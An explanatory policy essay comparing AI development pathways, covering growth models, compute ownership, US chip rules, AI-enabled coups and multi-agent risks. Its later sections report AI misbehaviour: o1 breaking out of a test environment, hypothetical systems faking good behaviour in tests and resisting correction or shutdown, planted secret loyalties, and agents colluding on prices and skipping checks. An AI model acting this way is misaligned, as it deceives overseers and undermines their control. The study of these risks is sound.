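The low growth in Tool World also comes partly from an assumption. In the equations, tools speed up research but don't directly make other workers more productive. A tool that let a lawyer handle twice as many cases would add nothing to output except through any effect on research. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14–60% across a range of occupations. If tools made all workers 50% more productive by 2045, output would be about 30% higher than in the published Tool World. That would add roughly 1.3 percentage points to annual growth and close half of the median gap.

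In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster than Agent World. This seems to be a quirk of the equations, because the research equation for Agent World leaves out the help that tools give human researchers. A country with few agents can therefore do less research than a country with none. In reality, people with access to agents could keep using tools.

Sytsma finds that most of the gain arrives only when agents make up at least 90% of researchers. Annual growth in 2045 then exceeds Tool World's by at least 15 percentage points, and by more than 30 in one part of the analysis. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, the gain is small. In the model, having cheap and numerous agents causes both the growth and the high share of agents, so the finding is not evidence that a country could cause a boom by replacing its last human scientists.

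### Wages, and how much safety is worth

The model contains no wages or income distribution, so it can't show whether most people would be better off in Agent World. But wages can be calculated from its production function if we assume that employers pay each worker what an extra worker adds to output. In the example with three human-equivalents of AI labour for every person, output is 2.5 times as large, but wages fall by 38% because labour has become plentiful while capital hasn't. If investment later quadruples the capital stock, wages return to their old level, but human workers' share of national income, which fell from 65% to 16%, doesn't recover. Better technology would raise wages in both worlds, and faster in Agent World.

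Aguirre says that Korinek and colleagues modelled wages and found that they rise with automation up to a point, then collapse once AI can replace people entirely. This is one of Aguirre's reasons for stopping at tools. He still expects tools to displace a huge number of workers over several years, and thinks governments would probably need to provide a basic income or a stake in assets. Foresight's scenario includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens.

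Sytsma also calculates how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its slower growth. They would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP to a planner with little aversion to risk, and 1.2 times, or about $32 trillion for the United States, to a very risk-averse one. These sums are small next to the gap in 2045 because most of the extra output comes late and Sytsma discounts the future at 8% a year, which makes a dollar in 2045 worth 21 cents today. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

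The same figures show how much risk of catastrophe would cancel Agent World's whole advantage. If the catastrophe immediately wiped out all economic output, a chance of about 10% would be enough for the least risk-averse planner in Sytsma's table. For the others, any chance would be enough, because the standard formula treats a total loss as infinitely bad. That result is too extreme to guide policy, but even the 10% figure counts only lost output, not lives lost.

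Sytsma estimates that bringing self-replicating agents forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or about 5% per month. A company or government that expected to capture even a small part of that value would have a strong reason to break a tools-only rule.

### Why tools might become agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that a world of tools would be unstable. The economic argument is that people slow AI down. A trading program that has to wait for human approval will lose to a rival that doesn't, however fast it calculates. As AI improves, human involvement may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, human judgement used to add a great deal. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers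 also want results more than advice. For example, a driver who asks for directions would usually rather be at the destination already.

Gwern's technical argument is that letting a system make choices also improves its thinking. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. It may need about a thousand tests at random temperatures to find the answer to within one degree, but only ten if it can choose each temperature, because it can halve the range every time. AI systems can similarly choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which parts of a document to concentrate on. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

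There is also a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and just give advice. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The technical argument supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's title suggests. The program in the example only needs to choose its next test. It does not need money or long-term plans. AlphaGo learned by acting, yet Aguirre lists it among his controllable systems because the finished program only plays Go. A developer can therefore use these methods in training and still sell a tool. The proof compares performance but does not account for the harm from mistakes, so a tool that performs slightly worse may still be the better purchase.

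*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI for difficult tasks produces initiative whether developers want it or not. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If high general ability always brought such behaviour, a powerful and general tool would be impossible to build. One incident can't establish that, but it shows that intending to build a passive system doesn't guarantee getting one.

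In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool may advise its users to let it act as an agent. A hospital might ask a tool for the best plan to shorten its waiting lists within a fixed budget. The best plan would make good use of everything the hospital has, including the AI. Hiring ten more schedulers would help, but letting the AI run the schedule might help more and cost less. The tool could recommend this without any desire for power if it accurately assessed its own usefulness. The hospital could exclude plans that give the AI control, but then the best remaining plan might be to commission a second AI to do the job.

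In both Armstrong's example and Gwern's economic argument, a person still decides to hand over control, so people can resist the pressure to do so. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though Gwern expects the pressure to remain. If the claim about training is true, however, no law or change in prices could make it safe to treat a powerful general tool as passive.

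### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The market has moved as Gwern predicted. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind other abilities, but big companies were devoting vast resources to it. By August 2026, according to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), AI development was increasingly drawing on systems' capacity to act, which gives users abilities that passive systems lack.

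The Remote Labor Index measures part of this change by giving AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

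A rise of that size can change whether it is worth trying an agent before hiring a freelancer. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $30, and it costs $60 to have a person check the result and send failures to the freelancer. Trying the agent first costs $675 on average at a 2.5% success rate, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly, but only about $442 at 41.3%.

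Paying a person to check the work is still worthwhile at that point. If the checker catches every failure, the $60 is well spent whenever an uncaught failure would cost the buyer at least $102 more than one caught early. At a success rate of 95%, that extra cost would have to be at least $1,200, and at 99%, at least $6,000. So as agents improve, buyers will stop checking cheap and reversible work first, and will keep people involved longest where mistakes are expensive. The index doesn't measure how often buyers have already stopped checking, or test whether a person with a good tool would beat the agent, which is the comparison that matters most for a tools-only policy.

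The technical dispute is harder to settle with this evidence. Companies set out to build agents, so their success doesn't show that equally capable tools were impossible. It does show that the step from tools to agents is short. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily get it to carry out long tasks without much oversight, and in 2025 he cited GPT-4 as a model that fell short. The models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested in 2026 directed research projects that used up to 40 hours of chip time. Today's best general models would probably fall into Aguirre's strictest licensed tier, so adopting his policy now would restrict products that people already use. He warns that withdrawing a system already in use is exceedingly difficult.

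### Could rules hold the line?

Strict liability works by changing which product is more profitable. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If victims have to prove fault and succeed one time in ten, the company expects to pay only $2 million and chooses the agent. Under strict liability it expects to pay the full $20 million and chooses the tool.

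But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one is worth $500 million, it expects to pay at most $5 million a year, and the agent is profitable again. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent against the largest disasters. Aguirre accepts that it is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm, so he adds licences, court orders to stop dangerous work and the compute caps. These measures would have to apply in rival countries too. Armed forces are especially hard to cover, since governments that fear falling behind tend to exempt them, as the EU's AI Act does.

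*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that the more people trust a tool, the less carefully they check its answers, and that they lose the skill to do so, like drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking. If a rule required a person to approve every action, people might then give approval without using their judgement. Aguirre's version would also require people to stay central to important decisions, and any autonomous part would need a guarantee that states the chance of failure and gives a reason to believe that figure. Engineers can already prove such properties for short programs, but not for large neural networks.

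A tools-only policy could also make agents more dangerous when they arrive. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models that are good at planning will speed up any agent that someone later builds on them. Since people will probably build agents anyway, the post suggests it might be better to have them early, while planners are still weak. That would give up the time that Foresight's experts hoped to use for preparation, so it makes sense only if better planners would add more danger than the preparation would remove. But the overhang is a problem for any pause that lets tools keep improving. After ten years, the permitted tools might have nearly everything an agent needs, and a single developer who broke the rules could turn one into a very capable agent almost at once.

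## Who gains power on each pathway?

Power over AI can become concentrated in its development, supply or use. Whoever can build the leading models has power over development, and whoever owns the data centres or sells access to the models running in them has power over supply. Whoever decides what the AI does, including what it must refuse to do, has power over use. The company that wanted a lung drug might have to deal with a developer that trained the model, a cloud company that runs it, and a health ministry that decides which diseases it may work on.

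The number of AI systems can differ from the number of people who hold power, although people often assume that one dominant system means one ruler and many components mean many power holders. The table shows ways this can happen.

| Pathway | Development | Supply | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system pathway | One project | The owner alone, or many competing resellers | The owner, a government, or a consortium |
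| Component pathway | Many makers of specialised systems | Possibly one orchestrator and a few data-centre owners | Many customers, within limits the orchestrator sets |
| Narrow-tool race | Different leaders in different domains | Often the same few chip and cloud companies | A handful of officials in each state |

One serious proposal for the single-system pathway, from Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is to let many companies adapt one project's models and compete to sell access to them. In a narrow-tool race, secrecy can leave the best tools in very few hands within each state. For example, a navy that can find enemy submarines is unlikely to tell its own parliament how. If the racing states all buy chips from one country, that country has some power over all of them.

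### Do many components mean many power holders?

On the component pathway, a supplier's power depends on how easily others can replace it. This pathway may therefore not spread power most widely, even though many firms can each build a part.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for a job that needs ten components, and each component costs $5 to run, leaving $50. If every component has several equally good suppliers but only one orchestrator can combine them, competition pushes component prices towards $5 and the orchestrator keeps nearly all of the $50. If several orchestrators compete but all need a component that only one company makes, that company takes most of the $50. Both markets have at least ten suppliers, but in each, one firm has most of the bargaining power and can cut off anyone it dislikes.

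Drexler's report describes AI research as divided among many independent groups, and he thinks they could automate it without merging. But he does not predict that AI services will spread power. Automation favours groups with private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If one group's private tools improved fast enough to make progress accelerate steeply, the gaps between groups could grow until the leader held nearly all the strong capabilities. The research would still consist of the same separate tasks, so the system's design would not show whether one company or many owned it.

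Drexler also thinks centralised development can learn faster, because it can pool experience from every system in use. In his example, self-driving cars meet a certain dangerous situation once in 100 million miles, and each car drives 30 miles a day. A company with a million cars meets the situation about every three days, while a company with 10,000 cars meets it about every eleven months. The smaller company may never catch up, even if its engineers are equally good.

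He sees possible advantages in both arrangements. Capabilities are easier to control centrally when they are held in one place. Dividing complementary capabilities among several organisations makes the organisations depend on each other, and can let each see more of what the others are doing. The advantage of dividing them disappears if the components all run on one company's base model, because a single update from that company could change how all of them behave.

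### Who has the models and the chips

Computing power is fairly evenly spread among the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five companies was using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
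| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10% |

The five are about as concentrated as four or five firms of equal size, according to a standard measure that squares each share, adds up the squares and takes the inverse, which gives 4.5 here. Their ranking is uncertain because Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, and other kinds of AI such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

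Ownership of compute is more concentrated, and is becoming more so. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, some of which compete with them, so a leading developer can depend on a rival for compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025.

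OpenAI and Anthropic, the two biggest renters of AI compute, may soon use a much larger share of the world's total. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then reach about 47% after three years and 84% after five.

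That is unlikely to happen smoothly. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the two companies had used most of the spare capacity, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to grow fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### A rule on renting chips

The five largest owners of AI compute are all American, so the US government has legal authority over most of the world's AI compute without owning much of it. It had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. In November 2026, it used its authority to issue a new rule, which BIS (2026), the US agency in charge of export controls, says is meant to prevent customers from getting around the restrictions this way.

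Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

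The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of several connected buildings.

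The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts buyers with American headquarters. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, which may increase the share of compute that the five largest owners hold. At the same time, the United States formally withdrew most of an earlier rule that would have controlled exports of some models' weights. For now it relies on controlling the supply of chips, and leaves exports of finished models much freer than the previous administration planned.

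CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the restrictions are meant to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models. It's too early to know whether they work. Data centre operators have to know who ultimately owns their customers, and those customers have good reasons to hide it.

### From a lead to political power

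Access to the best AI in the world does not exempt a company from the law or a president from having to win elections. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to escape such limits, even in an established democracy.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within three days. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of refusing or leaking the plan, the chance that none of them does is 13%. If AI systems take over most of the work and the plot needs ten people, the chance is 82%. AI that could do the jobs of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and that was loyal only to the head of government, would remove this long-standing check on power.

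A government without a technical lead could still replace its staff with AI systems a year behind the best, provided they were good enough for the work. The danger comes from concentrated control over how the systems are used, so it exists on all three pathways, though to different degrees. In a race on narrow tools, autonomous weapons and surveillance tools could replace many soldiers and informers, but the government would still need people for other work, such as collecting taxes.

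Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its official owner but covertly serves someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. A military robot with a secret loyalty could pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the army deployed it. If AI systems do most AI research, they could pass the loyalty on to their successors.

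Secret loyalties become more dangerous as supply becomes more concentrated. If an army buys equal numbers of robots from four independent suppliers, one corrupt supplier controls a quarter of them. If all four suppliers build on the same base model, whoever trained that model could control all the robots. Secret loyalties are also more likely to be found when more outsiders can look for them. If one audit has a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty, five independent audits would have an 83% chance. Forethought thinks a single project could plant a secret loyalty more easily, because few people outside it would have the skill to expose one.

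The remaining route is exclusive access. A few senior people in a company or government could keep the strongest model for themselves and use it to plan strategy, persuade the public, break into computers or design weapons. This fits the single-system pathway best, because it requires development to be concentrated enough that rivals don't have a comparable model. Competition discourages it, since a company that hides its best model loses customers to one that doesn't.

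To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, look for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent providers. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI that can replace officials and soldiers far more completely than it does today. Automation could even make coups harder. One soldier in a hundred may refuse an illegal order, but every copy of a model trained to refuse it should do so. The people who decide what the model refuses would then have a great deal of power.

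### When a developer refuses a government

Anthropic and the Pentagon are in a dispute over this power. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and bars defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

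Even if the whole contract had been paid in one year, it would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026. A ban that extends to contractors is stronger pressure than the loss of that money, because other companies have to consider the Pentagon when they choose suppliers.

Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk designations in two courts because the Pentagon had issued them under two laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually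 unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The work on coups partly supports both sides. A developer that can change how a military system behaves could abuse that ability, and a secret loyalty would be the worst case. But a government that can remove every restriction on its AI has less need of people who might refuse an order. Anthropic's conditions were at least open, so the customer could read them and go elsewhere, which isn't possible with a secret loyalty.

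The case also complicates the argument for having several developers. Suppose there are four, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular government request. The chance that at least one refuses is 94%, but the government needs only one to agree, and the chance that all four refuse is 6%. A single developer would have a 50% chance of stopping the request, but the government would also have a stronger reason to take over a developer that was its only obstacle.

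### One Western project or several?

Some proposals would merge the West's AGI efforts into one project, probably under close American government supervision. Forethought compares how one project and several projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging would end most of the racing between Western companies. But regulation could also slow that race, and competition helps safety in some ways. Competing companies have reasons to examine their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

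The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling everyone's chips should increase the United States' lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At its recent rate of growth, OpenAI would reach that amount by itself in about eleven months, so pooling would bring a large but one-time gain.

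China might also respond by merging its own projects. Suppose the West is 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away. If merging cuts the West's remaining time by a quarter, its lead grows from 6 months to 12. If China then merges and cuts its time by a quarter too, the lead falls to 4.5 months, less than at the start. A merged Western project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, or provoke China into blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if its founders had justified it as a way to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to pause.

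Security has a similar problem. If three projects each have an independent 20% chance of having their best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 49%. A single project would be safer if its risk stayed at 20%, but it would be a more valuable target, and the advantage would be gone if stronger attacks raised its risk to 49%. Forethought thinks merging would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and an extra motive. Governments could also require or provide strong security for several projects.

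Forethought is most confident that merging projects would concentrate power. The single project would have no Western competitor, less reason to sell its best systems, and closer ties to the government. Its founders could set checks, such as a duty to publish its capabilities or a ban on political lobbying, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a later leader could drop them more easily.

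It finds the overall effect of merging very unclear, but tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That view depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, which Forethought puts below 10%. Suppose merging would cut this risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10% should then oppose merging, because it removes two points of risk and adds three, while someone who puts it at 30% should support merging, because it removes six. Forethought doubts that merging would reduce the risk of losing control by much, but it has not modelled the trade-off.

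A merger may also happen without anyone choosing it. Training costs could rise until only one project can afford them, or a leader could pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Forethought thinks neither is inevitable. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both make a profit. A government could force the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, effective compute rises tenfold in about eleven months, so this rule would do nothing about a three-month lead. It would matter more in an intelligence explosion, when a tenfold gap might open in weeks.

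Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. Some of the better versions give different kinds of power to different organisations. One project could train and test the basic models, while private companies adapt them and sell access. Or several companies could develop models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one.

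### Spreading power on purpose

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the same conflict more broadly. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted organisations can reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of concentrated power, while distributing them widely can do the opposite.

Supporters of d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration) hope to weaken this conflict. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposes to speed up technology but favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them attack. He also wants technologies to spread power instead of giving it to a small elite that decides for everyone. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections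 to posts.

Cleaner air matters to AI policy because it makes engineered diseases less dangerous, which weakens one reason for restricting AI models. Suppose 1,000 groups have access to a model that could help them make a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of trying. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is 63%. If defences stop 90% of attempts, the chance that one succeeds is about 10%. Restricting the model to ten groups, with no defences, would reduce it to 1%. Defences would have to stop 99% of attempts to make wide access equally safe. So d/acc can replace control over the most dangerous capabilities only if defences are very good, though a lower standard may be enough for less harmful ones.

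Foresight Institute, which consulted Buterin among others, chose d/acc as the second of its two scenarios because most accounts of the future assume AGI, short timelines or centralised control. In the scenario, local electricity networks stay connected to the national grid to earn money, but can disconnect instantly and run by themselves if it fails. Local farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. The scenario also describes a problem called "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poorer ones remain vulnerable. Decentralisation can therefore leave power with the communities that can afford to be independent. One reader commented that batteries that last for days are still prohibitively expensive, and that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient.

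Local power and food also do little to reduce the concentration of AI development. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do more. The think tank CFG sees them as a counterweight to model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners, if society has strong defences against misuse. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind the best models in quality. But users still need chips to run them, and anyone who needs more than a few hundred of the best chips will usually have to rent them from a company, which can refuse or be legally required to refuse by a government.

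## How do the dangers differ between pathways?

People can use AI to seize power, but AI can also do great harm when nobody intends any. Dafoe sorts the risks into three kinds. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, such as when a criminal gets an AI to break into a bank. An accident is unintended harm that developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. Structural risk comes from the combined choices of many people, even when each choice is reasonable. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl and climate change, although it is hard to blame either on any one driver or carmaker.

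Misuse, accidents and structural risks exist on every pathway, but in different proportions. Losing control of a dominant system would be mostly an accident, though a race could make it more likely. Networks of specialised systems add structural risks, while narrow tools mainly bring misuse and accidents from hasty use. Somebody could still prevent most misuse and most accidents by acting differently just before the harm occurs. With a structural risk, there may be no such person, so prevention has to start much earlier, with rules and incentives.

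### Losing control of one dominant system

A system can end up with a goal nobody wanted in two ways. Its developers may reward the wrong thing: if they train it to increase a company's reported profits, it may learn to falsify the accounts. Or they may reward the right thing, and the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training, such as gathering resources. It doesn't have to be conscious or hostile in either case, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

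The danger grows if the system can plan. It may work out that its developers would retrain it if they knew its goal, so it may behave well during tests. The developers then release it and give it access to money, computers and other AI systems. More resources help with almost any goal, and so does continuing to run. Once the system can prevent people from correcting it, it no longer has a reason to behave well.

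Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link in such a chain needs its own evidence. Cheating on a test doesn't show that a model could survive an attempt to shut it down. Humanity may be able to recover even from a global disaster.

The weakness of the single-system pathway is that people may be unable to recover from a failure. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and airlines fix their other planes. A dominant system that resisted correction could stop people from investigating and fixing its failures. Suppose a method of controlling AI has a 20% chance of failing with each new generation of systems. Over five generations, the chance of at least one failure is 67%. If people can recover, they suffer an accident or two and improve the method, but if they can't, they have a 67% chance of losing control permanently.

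Developers also can't safely test how the system behaves when it really could take over, which is the case that matters most. They have to infer this from weaker systems or simulations, and a capable system may recognise a simulation.

On the two pathways without a dominant system, a misaligned system would face others of similar strength, which might expose or resist it. That protection is weaker if the systems were trained similarly and share the same flaw. It could also be temporary, because one system might gradually become dominant.

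The best reason to expect a second attempt is that weaker systems will probably fail first, in ways people notice. Slow progress would allow more of these warnings. But a system that foresees the consequences of a small theft may not commit it, so people would get no warning, and repairs can hide a problem instead of solving it. Suppose a model deceives people in 100 kinds of situation and its developers can detect 90 of them. If they train away those 90, the model will look honest to them but still deceive people in the other ten.

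### When many agents fail together

A network of agents can do harm even if each agent does what its owner wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two rescue drones miscoordinate if they search the same valley and leave the next one unsearched. Agents are in conflict when they have different goals and fail to cooperate, as when two companies' buying agents bid against each other until both overpay. Agents collude when they cooperate even though people want them to compete.

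In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested collusion in a simulated market. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices repeatedly. Each could see its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers made each agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period, but they didn't tell the agents to cooperate.

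| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results are fairly encouraging for a network of many different agents, because most kinds of variety weakened collusion. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. But if most sellers rent the same model and give it the same instructions, they recreate the conditions that produced the 22%.

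Other experiments covered in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, suggest that collusion is hard to police. In one simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages, and regulatory oversight reduced the collusion. But agents can also coordinate by watching prices alone. In another study, the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level, so a monitor can't rely on that reasoning to detect collusion. Few of the studies observed agents trading together in a live market.

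Agents can also collude by neglecting to check each other. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents review each other's work on code. Agents were allowed to accept their partner's work only after seeing a complete log of the partner's actions. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages were limited to 200, so agents could obey the rule only by rejecting everything. But they earned ten points for each correct verdict, and most of the work was good, so they could earn more points by accepting it.

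Once a pair of agents had twice accepted each other's work, Cahyono saved their history and restarted the pair from that point under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule, using 15 histories for each of three models.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
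| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After one agent was replaced, the other still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, even with no reward. The newcomer always rejected unverified work when there was no reward, but often learned to break the rule too when rewards continued. Even when the newcomer came from a different model family, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

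The agents faced a rule they couldn't satisfy and settled on a workaround, as human colleagues often do, so "collusion" makes their behaviour sound more sinister than it was. When Cahyono let them send complete logs and planted faulty work, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. So an operator who finds agents skipping a check should first ask whether they are able to do it, and just removing the offending agent may leave the habit in place.

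### Cascades and unclear responsibility

An error that would be harmless in one agent can spread to others. Suppose each agent passes its results to ten others, and each recipient catches 95% of errors. Each faulty result then leads to an average of 0.5 new ones, and the error dies out after affecting about two agents in total. If recipients catch 91%, it affects about ten. If they catch 89%, each faulty result leads to more than one new one on average, and the error tends to keep spreading until there are no new agents to affect. A small fall in the quality of checking can therefore turn a contained error into a system-wide failure. Hammond and colleagues list such network effects among seven factors that make failures more likely, along with hidden information and feedback between agents that adapt to each other.

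After a cascade, it may be impossible to say who was at fault. Imagine that a translation agent drops a decimal point, a records agent copies the mistake, a checking agent approves it, and a hospital's ordering agent requests ten times the right dose of a drug. If four companies own these agents, each can argue that another should have prevented the error. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was responsible. But a court would first have to know which agents belonged to the "firm", and in an open network that could change with every task.

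### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for agent networks, on the assumption that each layer will sometimes fail.

The outermost layer is law and regulation. Governments would set safety standards, assign liability, prevent any group of agents from gaining too much computing power, and coordinate internationally so that dangerous networks could not escape the rules by operating from another country. Insurers would charge more for risky agents and could refuse to cover the riskiest.

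Agents would trade services in a market inside a "sandbox", a controlled environment with limited, monitored connections to the outside world. Each agent would have an identity it can't forge, tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, it would deposit money that it would forfeit if it misbehaved. Small charges on transactions would discourage agents from flooding the market with requests, and circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suddenly, as stock exchanges do in a crash.

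At a minimum, the agents must also resist malicious instructions, keep records that people can audit, and stop when an authorised person tells them to. The remaining layer is active monitoring by independent people and other AI systems. Monitors would look for clusters of agents that are becoming unusually capable or powerful, and after an incident, investigators would reconstruct what happened. Some alarm thresholds would have to stay secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit.

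Protecting each agent separately can't replace the other layers of protection. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, each pricing agent followed its instructions to make a profit, and the harm appeared only in the market price. Dangerous abilities can also be split between agents, for example when one can read confidential data and another can send messages to anyone. Tomašev and colleagues propose routing requests between such agents through a monitored gateway. If an agent has already handed parts of its task to others, stopping that agent isn't enough, and a shutdown also has to stop the delegated work throughout the network.

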